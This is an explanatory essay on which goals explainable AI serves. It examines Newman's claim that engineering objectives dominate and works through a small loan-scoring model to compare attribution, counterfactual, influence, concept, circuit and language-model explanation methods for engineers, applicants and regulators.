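# Which Objectives Explainable AI Serves, and Why Engineering Goals Come First

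## What is explainable AI meant to achieve, and for whom?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produces its outputs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a prominent funder of the field, states on its research programme's web page, *explainable artificial intelligence*, that human users should be able to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, repeats a similar definition of XAI as an effort to improve the transparency of AI and users' understanding of it. Under both definitions, the field exists for the people who use AI.

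Jessica Newman, a research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, argued in 2021 that explainable AI mostly helps engineers in practice. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published her article, *Explainability won't save AI*. Her argument depends on a list of objectives, the things people hope to achieve with an explanation, such as finding an error or contesting a decision. People who have drawn up such lists disagree about what belongs on them and about who wants what.

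### Opaque models and how to explain them

Most of the systems in question are machine learning models. A developer chooses the form of the model, the training data and a fitting procedure, which then sets the parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019) describes deep neural networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and today's largest models have many more. The developer can inspect every parameter and still not know why the model turned down a particular loan application, since usually no single parameter represents income or late payments. The reason, if there is one that a person could state, depends on how a great many parameters act together.

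Earlier AI systems were easier to inspect. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe logical and symbolic systems that could produce a trace of their inference steps, which served as the basis for an explanation. These explanations fell short of what users needed because they summarized the system's inner workings without giving users something they could act on. Even before neural networks made mechanisms hard to access, access to a mechanism did not guarantee understanding of it.

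Some models are opaque because their owners keep them secret. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) notes that people also use "black box" for these proprietary models. Better techniques for explaining complex models don't help people if the owner denies them access.

An explanation method produces information about why a model gives its outputs. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, accept two ways to make a system explainable. A developer can use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its decision rule, such as a short list of if-then rules. Or the developer can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes. Markus and colleagues require a post-hoc explanation to be both understandable to people and faithful, meaning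 that it accurately reflects what the model computes. A post-hoc explanation can be clear but inaccurate, whereas an interpretable model is faithful by design because it serves as its own explanation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three degrees of interpretability. The most demanding is simulatability, which means that a person can think through the whole model unaided. A neural network with a single unit passes this test, but a rule-based system with too many rules fails it, even though each rule is plain. Decomposability is less demanding, since a person need only understand each input, parameter and calculation separately. A model is algorithmically transparent if mathematical analysis can establish how it will behave in any situation it may face, which is possible for a linear model but not for a deep network.

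Among post-hoc methods, a feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to one output, and a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Both are local, meaning they concern a single output. Global explanations describe the model as a whole.

A system can fall between the two routes. The Royal Society describes one by the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that uses two neural networks. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of features such as haemorrhages, and the second derives a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can inspect the map, although each network alone is what people call a black box.

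The usual reason for accepting a post-hoc explanation, despite the risk that it is wrong, is that it allows the use of a more accurate model. Gunning and Aha describe an apparent tension in which the best-performing techniques are often the least explainable, though the graph they use to show this is, in their word, "notional". The Royal Society is less pessimistic and holds that for some applications an interpretable model may be just as accurate.

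### Stakeholders

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or oversees a system, or is affected by its outputs. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts stakeholders into five classes: developers, deployers (such as the hospital manager who decides to bring in a diagnosis system), users, affected parties and regulators. One person can belong to several classes at once.

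Much of the argument over XAI depends on distinguishing end users from affected parties, who are easily confused. An end user, such as a doctor, loan officer or judge, works with a model's output or acts on it. An affected party, such as a patient, loan applicant or defendant, is the person the decision is about, and may never see the system. Langer and colleagues separate the two groups. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues partly merge them in a class they call users affected by model decisions. Newman does something similar when her example of explaining a credit score to a "user" is a list of the factors that lowered that person's score. That person is an affected party, and the end user would be the lender. When she later writes that XAI neglects user understanding, she could mean either group.

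People want different things from explanations. DARPA's programme was meant for end users, and Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue. The analyst needs to know whether to rely on the current output and on later ones. Members of the public who took part in the research for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) had other purposes. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another thought an explanation might show a person that there was no reason to appeal, and a third, thinking of someone with a low credit score, wanted to hear how to improve it. None of these purposes requires understanding how the model works in general.

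The Royal Society expects developers to want technical detail about how a system works and regulators to want assurance about how it processes data, so a single decision may need several explanations.

### Newman's twelve objectives

Newman divides the field into three domains, engineering, deployment and governance, rather than starting from these stakeholders. She gives each domain four objectives.

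| Domain | Objective | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Ensure efficacy | Justifying results, for example by making sure that an outcome was not an error |
| Engineering | Improve control | Seeing the system's vulnerabilities and flaws |
| Engineering | Improve performance | Finding and fixing gaps in the training data or environment |
| Engineering | Discover information | Learning new patterns and strategies from the model |
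| Deployment | Explain its rationale | Describing why something happened as well as what happened |
| Deployment | Characterise strengths and weaknesses | Telling a user under what conditions the system will succeed |
| Deployment | Inform future expectations | Conveying how the system will behave, and so when to use it |
| Deployment | Promote human-machine cooperation | Enabling partnership and coordination |
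| Governance | Promote trust | Giving users confidence that the system is an effective tool for its purpose |
| Governance | Protect against bias | Identifying biased correlations that come from skewed data or design choices |
| Governance | Follow regulations and policies | Meeting regulatory standards and policy requirements |
| Governance | Enable human agency | Meeting society's expectations about people's say in decisions |

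Each group of four comes from one document, and the documents are of very different kinds.

The engineering objectives go back to *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (Adadi and Berrada, 2018), a survey published in an IEEE journal. Adadi and Berrada reviewed 381 papers and gave at least four overlapping reasons for explaining a system: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. Newman treats this list as the engineers' view, but Adadi and Berrada were sorting the reasons the literature offers for XAI in general.

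For deployment, Newman draws on an overview of DARPA's programme, which began in May 2017. DARPA defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. These are three of her four objectives almost word for word. The fourth, cooperation, probably comes from DARPA's description of AI systems as "partners" of the people who work with them. Engineering concerns play a modest part in this scheme. Gunning and Aha's framework for evaluating explanations covers the user's satisfaction, mental model of the system, task performance and trust, and treats identifying and correcting errors as "extra credit".

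The governance objectives come from a 2019 briefing by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. The briefing gave seven reasons for wanting interpretable systems, and Newman kept four. She left out improving a system's design, assessing its risks and vulnerabilities, and verifying its outputs. All three largely concern developers and would fit under engineering, so she may have omitted them to avoid duplication. Their absence still makes policymakers and engineers look further apart than they do in the briefing.

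Newman also observes that engineers treat a system as constantly changing, whereas people in the other two domains seem to expect it to stay the same. This puts their objectives in conflict, because an update that raises accuracy can invalidate what a user has learned about when to rely on the system, and can make the model differ from the version a regulator approved.

### Longer lists

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide the field differently, into nine goals, and list the papers that state each one. More than 100 papers in their review state the goal of informativeness, which means giving people information about a model's inner relations so that they can relate its output to their own decision. About 50 state transferability, the goal of understanding a model well enough to reuse it or improve its performance. The other goals are accessibility for non-experts (31 papers), confidence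 in the model's stability (15), fairness (14), trustworthiness (9), interactivity (8), causality (7) and privacy (1).

Transferability, which ranks second, clearly belongs with Newman's engineering objectives. Informativeness is harder to place because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assign it to every audience, and it fits "explain its rationale" as well as it fits anything engineers want. The figures strongly support Newman's view if informativeness counts as an engineering objective, but weigh against it if informativeness counts as a user objective. Either way, they show what authors hoped their methods would achieve, which differs from what the methods do achieve.

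Langer and colleagues compiled a list of 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications. They assign security to everybody and, of the rest, 13 to users, eight to developers and three to affected parties, with some shared. They assign both control over a system and scientific insight to users, whereas Newman counts them as engineering objectives. This difference should not carry too much weight, because where a paper named no stakeholder, Langer and colleagues made the assignment themselves, on what they describe as mostly common-sense grounds. They also use "control" to mean that humans retain control of a system, while Newman has the discovery of flaws in mind. Langer and colleagues also found that only a minority of the publications tested whether explanations help with a given desideratum, while most merely claimed it.

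### What Newman claims, and on what basis

She uses "efficacy" to mean whether a system does its intended task correctly and for acceptable reasons. Explanations help with this by letting someone check results. She uses "performance" to mean how well a system does its task, as measured by accuracy or a similar score, and explanations help improve it by showing what to change. A model can score well and still lack efficacy, for instance when it recognises a disease by a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images.

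Newman writes that the many explanation methods in use map mainly onto a small subset of the twelve objectives, among which ensuring efficacy and improving performance "appear to be the best represented". She does not hedge her claim that other objectives are neglected, including user understanding and insight into broader effects on society.

Insight into effects on society is not one of the twelve objectives. Protecting against bias and enabling human agency come closest, but both are narrower. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes something similar. Its "impact explanation" covers the steps an organisation has taken to consider and monitor its system's effects on individuals and wider society. Because this is an account of the organisation's conduct, no technique that takes a model and returns feature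 scores could generate it. If explanation methods neglect this objective, that may be because it falls outside what they are meant to do.

Newman's evidence comes from two interview studies from 2020 and a machine learning engineer's account of cases in which explanations worked for internal debugging but not for engaging users. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to roughly 30 people about how 20 organisations use explanations, and Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM. Newman did not count explanation methods or sort a sample of them by objective.

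The interviews mainly concern what organisations do with explanations, but her conclusion is about which objectives the methods map onto. A feature attribution that helps an engineer find a bug could in principle also go to a rejected applicant. If the organisation never sends it, the reason may be privacy, cost, or a wish to avoid trouble, none of which is a property of the method. The hedge "appear to be" seems right for this kind of evidence, and the statement about neglect could have used one too.

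### The trouble with "justify" and "efficacy"

Newman puts two objectives at the top, one of them partly because of how she read her source. Adadi and Berrada called this objective "explain to justify". Newman glosses it as justifying results, "for example to ensure that an outcome was not made erroneously", and lists it in her table as "ensure efficacy". *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* uses the heading more broadly, to include the reasons for a particular outcome (especially an unexpected one), an auditable way of defending decisions as fair and ethical, and compliance with law. The law in question is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in which Adadi and Berrada find a "right to explanation", though the existence of that right was in dispute.

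Other sources emphasise different aspects of justification. Markus and colleagues, summarising the same survey, describe its first motivation as justifying decisions and complying with the right to explanation. Guidance from the University of York uses "explain to justify" to mean providing the justification that an assurance or regulatory process may require. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) links justification to credibility, with the aim of winning the trust of users or of the people a model affects.

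If justifying means checking for errors, it is an engineering objective. If it means legal compliance, it duplicates "follow regulations and policies", and if it means credibility, it duplicates "promote trust". Newman files both under governance, so on either of the last two readings, one of her two leading objectives no longer counts as engineering.

This weakens her case less than it might seem to, because engineers in the first interview study used explanations for sanity checks, whatever one calls the activity. One could move these checks to "improve control", which Markus and colleagues paraphrase as identifying and correcting mistakes. They also complain that Adadi and Berrada's four reasons omit a common one, verifying whether a model has other properties people want, such as fairness, robustness or privacy. Newman's rewording can be seen as partly fixing this omission, since it covers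 checking, but only in the engineering column, and other people want to check models too.

Newman sees agreement across all three domains that explanations should provide assurance that a system is effective and appropriate for its task. This goal therefore appears three times in her table under different names. For engineers, it is "ensure efficacy". DARPA's users want to know under what conditions a system will succeed, which Newman labels "characterise strengths and weaknesses", and the Royal Society's users want confidence that it is an effective tool, which she labels "promote trust". Langer and colleagues also divide the goal, into accuracy and verification, which they assign to developers, and effectiveness, which they assign to both developers and users.

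Efficacy is also a legal concern. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives five purposes of explainability from legal requirements. One is control over system performance, where explanations push providers to test their systems and disclose anything that might affect safety and quality. Another is the evaluation of individual outputs, so that the people overseeing a system can catch bad ones. The paper mentions helping data scientists improve their models only later, among objectives outside the five. The ICO also includes a "safety and performance" explanation among those for people affected by AI-assisted decisions.

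The word "ensure" is too strong in any case. Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways an explanation can satisfy someone's wish for, say, a fair system. It can enable the person to judge whether the system is fair, or it can make the system fairer. Explanations mostly do the former, and making the system fairer requires someone to act on what they have learned. The same applies to efficacy. If an attribution shows that a model relies on the wrong feature, an engineer can retrain the model, a doctor can disregard its output, and a patient can at most object.

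Evidence that engineers can use explanations to check models is weak evidence that doctors or patients can. Nor does their trust in a system show that the explanation has served them. The Royal Society warns that plausible-seeming explanations could mislead users about a system's effectiveness. An explanation that did so would meet the objective "promote trust" but fail on efficacy for that user.

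## Which objectives can each kind of explanation method serve?

An explanation method can serve an objective only if it computes something relevant to that objective. Some methods divide a model's score among its inputs, some search for an input that would have produced a different outcome, and others look for influential training records or structure inside a network. A small loan model shows most of these differences.

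Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, late payments and an index of the district they live in. The average applicant earns 40 thousand dollars, has one late payment and lives in a district with an index of 5. The average score is 0.60. Each additional thousand dollars of income adds 0.004, each late payment takes off 0.10, and each point of the district index adds 0.02:

score = 0.60 + 0.004 × (income − 40) − 0.10 × (late payments − 1) + 0.02 × (district index − 5)

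The lender approves scores of 0.50 or more. One applicant earns 30 thousand dollars, has two late payments and lives in a district with an index of 2. She scores 0.40, so the lender rejects her. Readers can follow this model without a post-hoc explanation, so they can easily check each method's output by hand.

### Feature attribution

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts feature attribution methods into those that perturb the input and those that use gradients, and notes that a gradient is the limiting case of a very small perturbation.

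Shapley values are a perturbation method borrowed from cooperative game theory, where they divide a game's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula for the contribution of feature i, which in slightly simplified notation is:

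φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the features count equally. The second is the change in output from adding feature i to S.

If the three loan features are independent, learning the applicant's income moves the expected score by 0.004 × (30 − 40) = −0.04, whatever else is known. Her late payments contribute −0.10 and her district −0.06. The three contributions add up to −0.20, the gap between her score and the average. Shapley values therefore show how far each feature moved this person's score from the average.

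Three features have only eight subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so software has to approximate. It also needs a definition of an unknown feature, since the model cannot run without a value for income. The formula in Hashemi and colleagues' survey compares models trained with and without the feature. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, in theory uses the expected output given the known features. In practice, it also assumes, among other things, that the features are independent, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues point out in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021).

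That assumption can change what the numbers mean. Suppose the lender also records which of two equally large groups an applicant belongs to, but the model gives this no weight. Incomes and late payments are the same in both groups, while the district index averages 7 in group A and 3 in group B. The rejected applicant belongs to group B. If the software treats the features as independent, her group receives zero. If it instead uses the expected score given the features already known, learning her group alone lowers that score from 0.60 to 0.56, and her group receives −0.02 and her district −0.04. Zero is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses, while −0.02 is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether scores carry information about group membership.

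Gradient methods start from the slope of the output with respect to each input. In the loan model, the slopes are 0.004, −0.10 and 0.02 for every applicant, so they cannot show why this one scored below average. For an image, the slopes form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the output. Bhatt and colleagues caution that a large gradient does not necessarily explain anything to a stakeholder, because it describes the effect of an infinitesimal change that may not be feasible.

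*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes several refinements. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change along the path. DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, such as an all-black image.

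The results of Integrated Gradients depend heavily on the baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, it gives the same −0.04, −0.10 and −0.06 as the Shapley calculation. With a baseline of zero on every feature, it gives +0.12 for income, −0.20 for late payments and +0.04 for the district. Her income and district now count in her favour because she is compared with someone who has no income and lives in a district with an index of zero. An explanation that leaves out the baseline could mislead her about which features hurt her application.

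LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple model g to the results. It chooses g to minimise:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. If g is linear, the explanation is its coefficients, which show how the output responds to each feature near this input.

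Some related methods describe the whole model. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much the model's performance drops. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies. For income in the loan model, the plot is a straight line. These plots can average over combinations of values that hardly exist, such as very high incomes in the poorest districts. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem by using slopes only from cases with similar values.

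Attribution suits the engineering objective of ensuring efficacy, particularly when two models are about equally accurate. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient was ready to come off a ventilator, with accuracies of 86.5 and 87.1 per cent. The attribution method DeepLIFT showed that the slightly less accurate network put more weight on factors a clinician would consider, such as the depth of breaths and the ventilator's mode, and almost none on age, gender or ethnicity. McDermid and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily make the network less biased, since a model that does not use protected characteristics can still produce biased results.

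Attributions do not show whether an output is correct, and they are hard to combine across many cases. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study used heatmaps to check whether its smile detector looked at drivers' mouths. The maps helped engineers diagnose errors in single videos, but averaging pixel scores over 100 million frames produced nothing meaningful, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. A user who wants to know when the detector fails needs its error rates under different conditions, and heatmaps do not provide them.

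### Why LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree

LIME and KernelSHAP both explain a prediction with a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the original around one case. For the rejected applicant, LIME with a linear surrogate recovers the original model's slopes, so income gets a positive coefficient of 0.004. KernelSHAP gives income a contribution of −0.04. The signs differ even though the original model is linear and both results are correct. LIME's coefficient means that more income would help her, while KernelSHAP's contribution means that her current income lowers her score relative to the average.

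In a more complex model, the methods also use different information. Poyiadzi and colleagues compared six surrogate methods by where they sample. LIME draws points around the case and weights them by distance. The default width of that weighting depends on the number of features, not on the shape of the model. KernelSHAP keeps some of the case's feature values, replaces the others with background values, and weights each combination by how many features it kept. These combinations can lie far from the original case. GSLS finds the nearest point with the opposite outcome and samples around it.

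Suppose the lender ignored any income above 60 thousand dollars. For an applicant who earns 90 thousand, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would give income a weight of about zero, because earning a few thousand more or less wouldn't change the score. KernelSHAP would give income a positive contribution, because most applicants earn less. LIME's result would help someone decide whether to ask for a raise before applying, and KernelSHAP's would help someone understand why the score is high.

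Poyiadzi and colleagues ran LIME and KernelSHAP with default settings on one prediction from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and got conflicting explanations. There is no basis for preferring either one until someone decides which question the explanation should answer. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. In their credit example, a rejected customer wants to know how she differs from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator is looking for signs of discrimination. The researchers expect these needs to call for different mathematical objectives.

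Some disagreement arises because LIME's output varies with the random sample it draws. Bhatt and colleagues cite work that traces part of LIME's fragility to this sampling. An organisation in their study preferred Shapley values because LIME's explanations did not match human intuition. Matching intuition is a risky test for anyone checking a model, since a faithful explanation of a badly behaved model should look strange.

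### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual, the method in Bhatt and colleagues' formulation searches for the input c that solves:

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the actual input, f(x) is the decision, and d measures distance. The rejected applicant needs another 0.10. An income of $55,000, one fewer late payment, or a district index of 7 would be enough.

The choice of d determines which of these is closest. Hashemi and colleagues describe an early version that divides each change by the feature's typical deviation from its median. If those deviations are 10 for income, 1 for late payments and 2 for the district index, the three changes have distances of 2.5, 1 and 2.5, and the method returns one fewer late payment. The applicant cannot undo a late payment, though she could wait for it to drop off her record. A later version, called actionable recourse,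 searches only among feasible actions and measures a change by how far it moves someone up or down the population's ranking. If it excludes changes to her payment history and address, it returns the higher income.

Even a feasible change may not work, because a counterfactual describes the model and leaves out how features affect one another in the world. Suppose the applicant takes a job that pays 55 thousand dollars but has to move to a district with an index of 1. Her score is then 0.48, and the lender rejects her again. The method correctly calculated the effect of raising her income alone, but taking the job also changed her district.

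Counterfactuals are easy for a layperson to read, and they can show that a decision depended on one disputed fact. This makes them relevant to human agency and, to a lesser extent, to explaining the system's rationale. But they reveal little about the reasons for the original score, since several very different changes may each lead to approval.

Engineers can also use the search for a counterfactual to test a model's robustness. Bhatt and colleagues observe that this search has the same form as the search for an adversarial example, a small and often imperceptible change that makes a model err. One company they interviewed measured how much an image had to change before a filter for adult and violent content missed it, and used the average to compare models. A larger average meant a more robust filter. This directly serves the objective of improving control because it exposes a weakness,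 but the person who uploaded the image learns nothing useful from it.

### Influential training examples

Some methods trace an output back to the data that shaped the model. The direct approach is to delete a training record, retrain the model and see how the output changes, but repeating this for every record is impractical with a large dataset. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training record z and a case x, the influence is:

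I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. ∇L(z) shows how the loss on record z changes as the parameters change. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss over the training data curves, and multiplying by its inverse gives the shift in parameters from giving z slightly more weight. ∇L(x) converts that shift into a change in the loss on x. A negative result means that giving z more weight would improve the model's fit to x.

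Influence scores are most obviously useful to an engineer who wants to improve performance. If a past borrower's income was entered in the lender's training data as $300,000 instead of $30,000, that record could distort the income coefficient. The engineer could find the record by its high influence score, correct it, and retrain the model.

Influence scores are harder to turn into explanations for customers. An insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted to show drivers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. Computing the matrix H took too long to give answers on demand; for a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. Many of the most influential records were also outliers that mattered for every driver, so the method picked out unusual drivers instead of ones similar to the customer. That result might help an engineer looking for bad data, but it is useless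 to the customer. Showing customers the records of real people also raises privacy problems.

### Concepts and sparse autoencoders

Pixels and individual words are often too small to make a good explanation. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depended on a haemorrhage, which no single pixel represents. Concept-based methods look for such concepts in a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input.

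In one well-known method, testing with concept activation vectors, a person chooses the concept and collects examples with and without it. A simple classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the direction that separates them stands for the concept. The method then calculates, for each input of a given class, whether a small step in that direction would raise the model's score for the class:

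concept score = share of inputs in the class for which ∇h(a) · v > 0

Here, a is the input's activations, h is the part of the model that turns them into a class score, and v is the concept's direction. A score near one means the concept almost always raises the class score. The method can test only concepts that someone proposes, which limits it when an engineer doesn't know what the model has learned.

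A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring features without a list of concepts. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations a of the first as a combination of many possible features, only a few of them active at once:

features = ReLU(W a + b), reconstruction = D × features + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the squared difference between a and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the penalty keeps most features at zero. A person or a language model then reads the inputs that most strongly activate a feature and labels it.

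The three-input loan model has no internal layers for these methods to examine. If the lender used a deep network that read raw bank transactions, a sparse autoencoder might find a feature that responds to payments to betting firms. An engineer could use the autoencoder to check what the network had learned, and a researcher might discover a pattern that nobody had suspected. But the feature's presence would not prove that it affects loan decisions, so the engineer would have to suppress it and see whether the scores change. The label given to the feature may also be too narrow or too broad, and the autoencoder's reconstruction always omits part of the network's original activity.

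These methods serve efficacy and discovery better than attribution does, because they can describe what a model relies on in terms closer to those people use. They are less useful to an affected party. A rejected applicant who learned that a betting feature was active could dispute it if she had placed no bets, but she would still need to know how much the feature affected the decision.

### Circuit analysis

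Circuit analysis goes further and asks which internal components produce a behaviour and how they pass information to one another. A common technique is activation patching. The researcher runs a network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the original output comes back:

effect = (patched output − second output) / (first output − second output)

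An effect of one means the component's activity is enough to restore the first output, and an effect of zero means it makes no difference for these inputs. In the bank-transaction network, the two inputs could be the same account with and without a missed rent payment. If patching one component restored 0.8 of the difference in score, the researcher would have good reason to think information about the missed payment passes through it. Researchers can repeat this for many components and the connections between them to produce a diagram of the computation.

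Changing the network and observing the result gives better evidence of cause than a correlation between activity and output. This method suits engineers who need to know which part of a system produces a flaw, and researchers who want to learn a strategy the model has found. However, the results may not hold for inputs or outputs other than those the researcher chose, and a component may look unimportant because another one takes over when it is changed.

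A full circuit diagram would explain the system's rationale more completely than an attribution does, but hardly any of the system's users could read it. A rejected applicant would gain little from learning which component the information about her rent passed through.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain outputs in ordinary prose, and often do so for their own answers. No formula defines how a written explanation relates to the model's computation. The model generates the explanation e in the same way as any other text, by sampling words from a probability distribution:

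e ~ P(text | question, answer, instructions)

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer depends on that text at least in the sense that the text is part of the model's input. But whether a model writes its explanation before or after the answer, the sampling procedure does not guarantee that the text describes what produced the answer, so experiments are needed to test whether it is faithful.

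*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) compares two older systems that produce similar sentences but explain different things. One explains the classification of a bird by its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye, which are present in the image and distinguish the species from similar ones. The other explains that a self-driving car is moving forward because there are no other cars in its lane, and derives this sentence from a map of what the controlling network attended to. Readers could not tell from the sentences alone that the first explains how the image fits the label, while the second is meant to reflect the system's internal state.

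The lender could give a language model the three Shapley contributions and have it write a letter to the applicant. The letter would be as reliable as the contributions and the language model's summary of them. If the lender gave the language model only the application and the decision, it could write an equally fluent letter that attributed the decision to a short employment history, which the loan model does not use. The applicant might then spend a year trying to fix something that does not affect the decision.

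Prose explanations are accessible and allow follow-up questions, so they are well suited to helping people and machines cooperate. They add little by themselves to the objectives that depend on correct information about the model, which is nearly all of them.

### What the engineer, the applicant and the regulator learn

Newman's Brookings article presents its credit-score example alongside one of a developer who uses a dashboard to explore how a model performs in hypothetical situations. The loan example shows how much it matters who reads the explanation, even when every reader starts from the same rejection.

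The engineer sees that late payments account for half of the applicant's shortfall and her district for 30 per cent. Counting late payments against her looks reasonable. The district index might predict repayment, or it might reflect where banks used to lend, so the engineer has a reason to investigate it. But the engineer cannot tell from the contributions whether rejecting the applicant was a mistake. That requires data on whether people with scores like hers repay their loans.

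The applicant learns that her late payments hurt her application most, and that one fewer would have brought approval. If one of the two late payments is a clerical error, she has a strong case for an appeal. This may well be the most valuable thing the explanation gives her, but she gets it only if the lender shows her the inputs as well as their contributions. The counterfactual about income gives her an income to aim for, as long as the lender doesn't change the model and nothing else about her changes in the meantime.

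The regulator learns that the model uses the district index and that the index lowered this applicant's score by 0.06. To judge whether the lender discriminates, the regulator has to examine other applicants too. In the two-group example, the index is on average four points lower in group B, which lowers the group's average score by 0.08. If the groups are otherwise alike, an applicant from group A with a score of 0.55 gets a loan, while her counterpart in group B scores 0.47 and doesn't. Each rejected person would receive a correct explanation, but none of the explanations would show the gap between the groups.

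Approval rates for each group would reveal any gap between them. The regulator would also want to know how often the lender rejects people in each group who would have repaid, since a difference in approval rates alone does not show whether the index is a fair predictor. Both figures require data on many applicants, including their group membership. Attribution can then help trace a gap to the district index, but it cannot replace comparing outcomes across groups.

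### Buchholz's means-end account

Buchholz generalizes this dependence on the reader. He starts from the principle that someone with a given end ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that end. An explanation has an epistemic end, which is to change what somebody knows or understands. The topic (which aspect of the model to explain) and the stakeholder (who receives the explanation) determine that end. The explanation method is the means, so it is suitable only if it furthers that end.

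He then adds the goal, which is the stakeholder's reason for wanting the explanation. To choose a method, one works backwards from the goal to the knowledge it requires, then to an instrument that can supply that knowledge. A method can fail by not giving the stakeholder the intended knowledge, or by giving knowledge that does not help with the goal.

Buchholz applies this to counterfactuals, which he accepts are good at explaining the relation between a model's inputs and outputs to the person the decision is about. He also thinks this knowledge helps people identify and contest adverse decisions. But it is not enough for recourse, a practical way to obtain a different decision, because recourse depends on causes in the world that the model may not represent. He concludes that people ought not to use counterfactuals for recourse. This seems too strict for simple cases, since the rejected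 applicant would do better with the income target than without it. Still, the job that forced her to move is an example of the problem he is worried about.

Buchholz's account helps to organise the choice of method but cannot settle it. Whether a method gives loan applicants the intended understanding is an empirical question, and he answers it from argument and the literature without testing applicants. He also allows that several methods may serve the same end, so even a precise specification can leave more than one suitable method.

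Newman's claim that methods map onto some objectives better than others has a gap, because part of the mapping is undefined when an objective doesn't specify a stakeholder. Her engineering objectives specify stakeholders trained to read a list of coefficients. But "explain its rationale" doesn't specify a reader, and an attribution that achieves this objective for a loan officer may fail for an applicant.

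### Published tables of methods and purposes

Several researchers have tried to write down such mappings. Buchholz's table lists four methods, each with a topic and stakeholder taken mainly from the stated aims of the paper that proposed it. Buchholz assigns LIME to people who operate a system or act on its output, and counterfactuals to people subject to a decision.

McDermid and colleagues start from the stakeholders instead, and give each a scenario, a purpose for the explanation and a time when it is needed. For a regulator who must approve a system before deployment, they suggest interpretable models, adversarial examples and influential training instances. For an accident investigator, they suggest KernelSHAP and counterfactuals, among other methods. They suggest interpretable models and counterfactuals for individual predictions to an expert user, such as a doctor. For a person who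 wants to challenge a prediction they received, they list KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and interpretable models.

The two tables differ on which explanation to give the rejected loan applicant. Buchholz would give her a counterfactual, while McDermid and colleagues give counterfactuals to the doctor and attributions to her. An attribution shows which factors counted against her and therefore what to dispute, and a counterfactual shows whether winning the dispute would change the decision. She would probably benefit most from having both. Neither table is based on tests with applicants. McDermid and colleagues call theirs illustrative, say that their list of purposes comes from their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and recommend further empirical study.

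Their table is also hard to reconcile with some of their other remarks. They recommend influential instances to regulators, yet say that these contribute more to a model's robustness than to explaining it directly. They also stress that no method in the table can give a normative explanation, which would justify a decision to the person affected by giving good reasons for it. For example, an attribution may show that the district index lowered a score, but only the people who chose to include the index can defend that choice.

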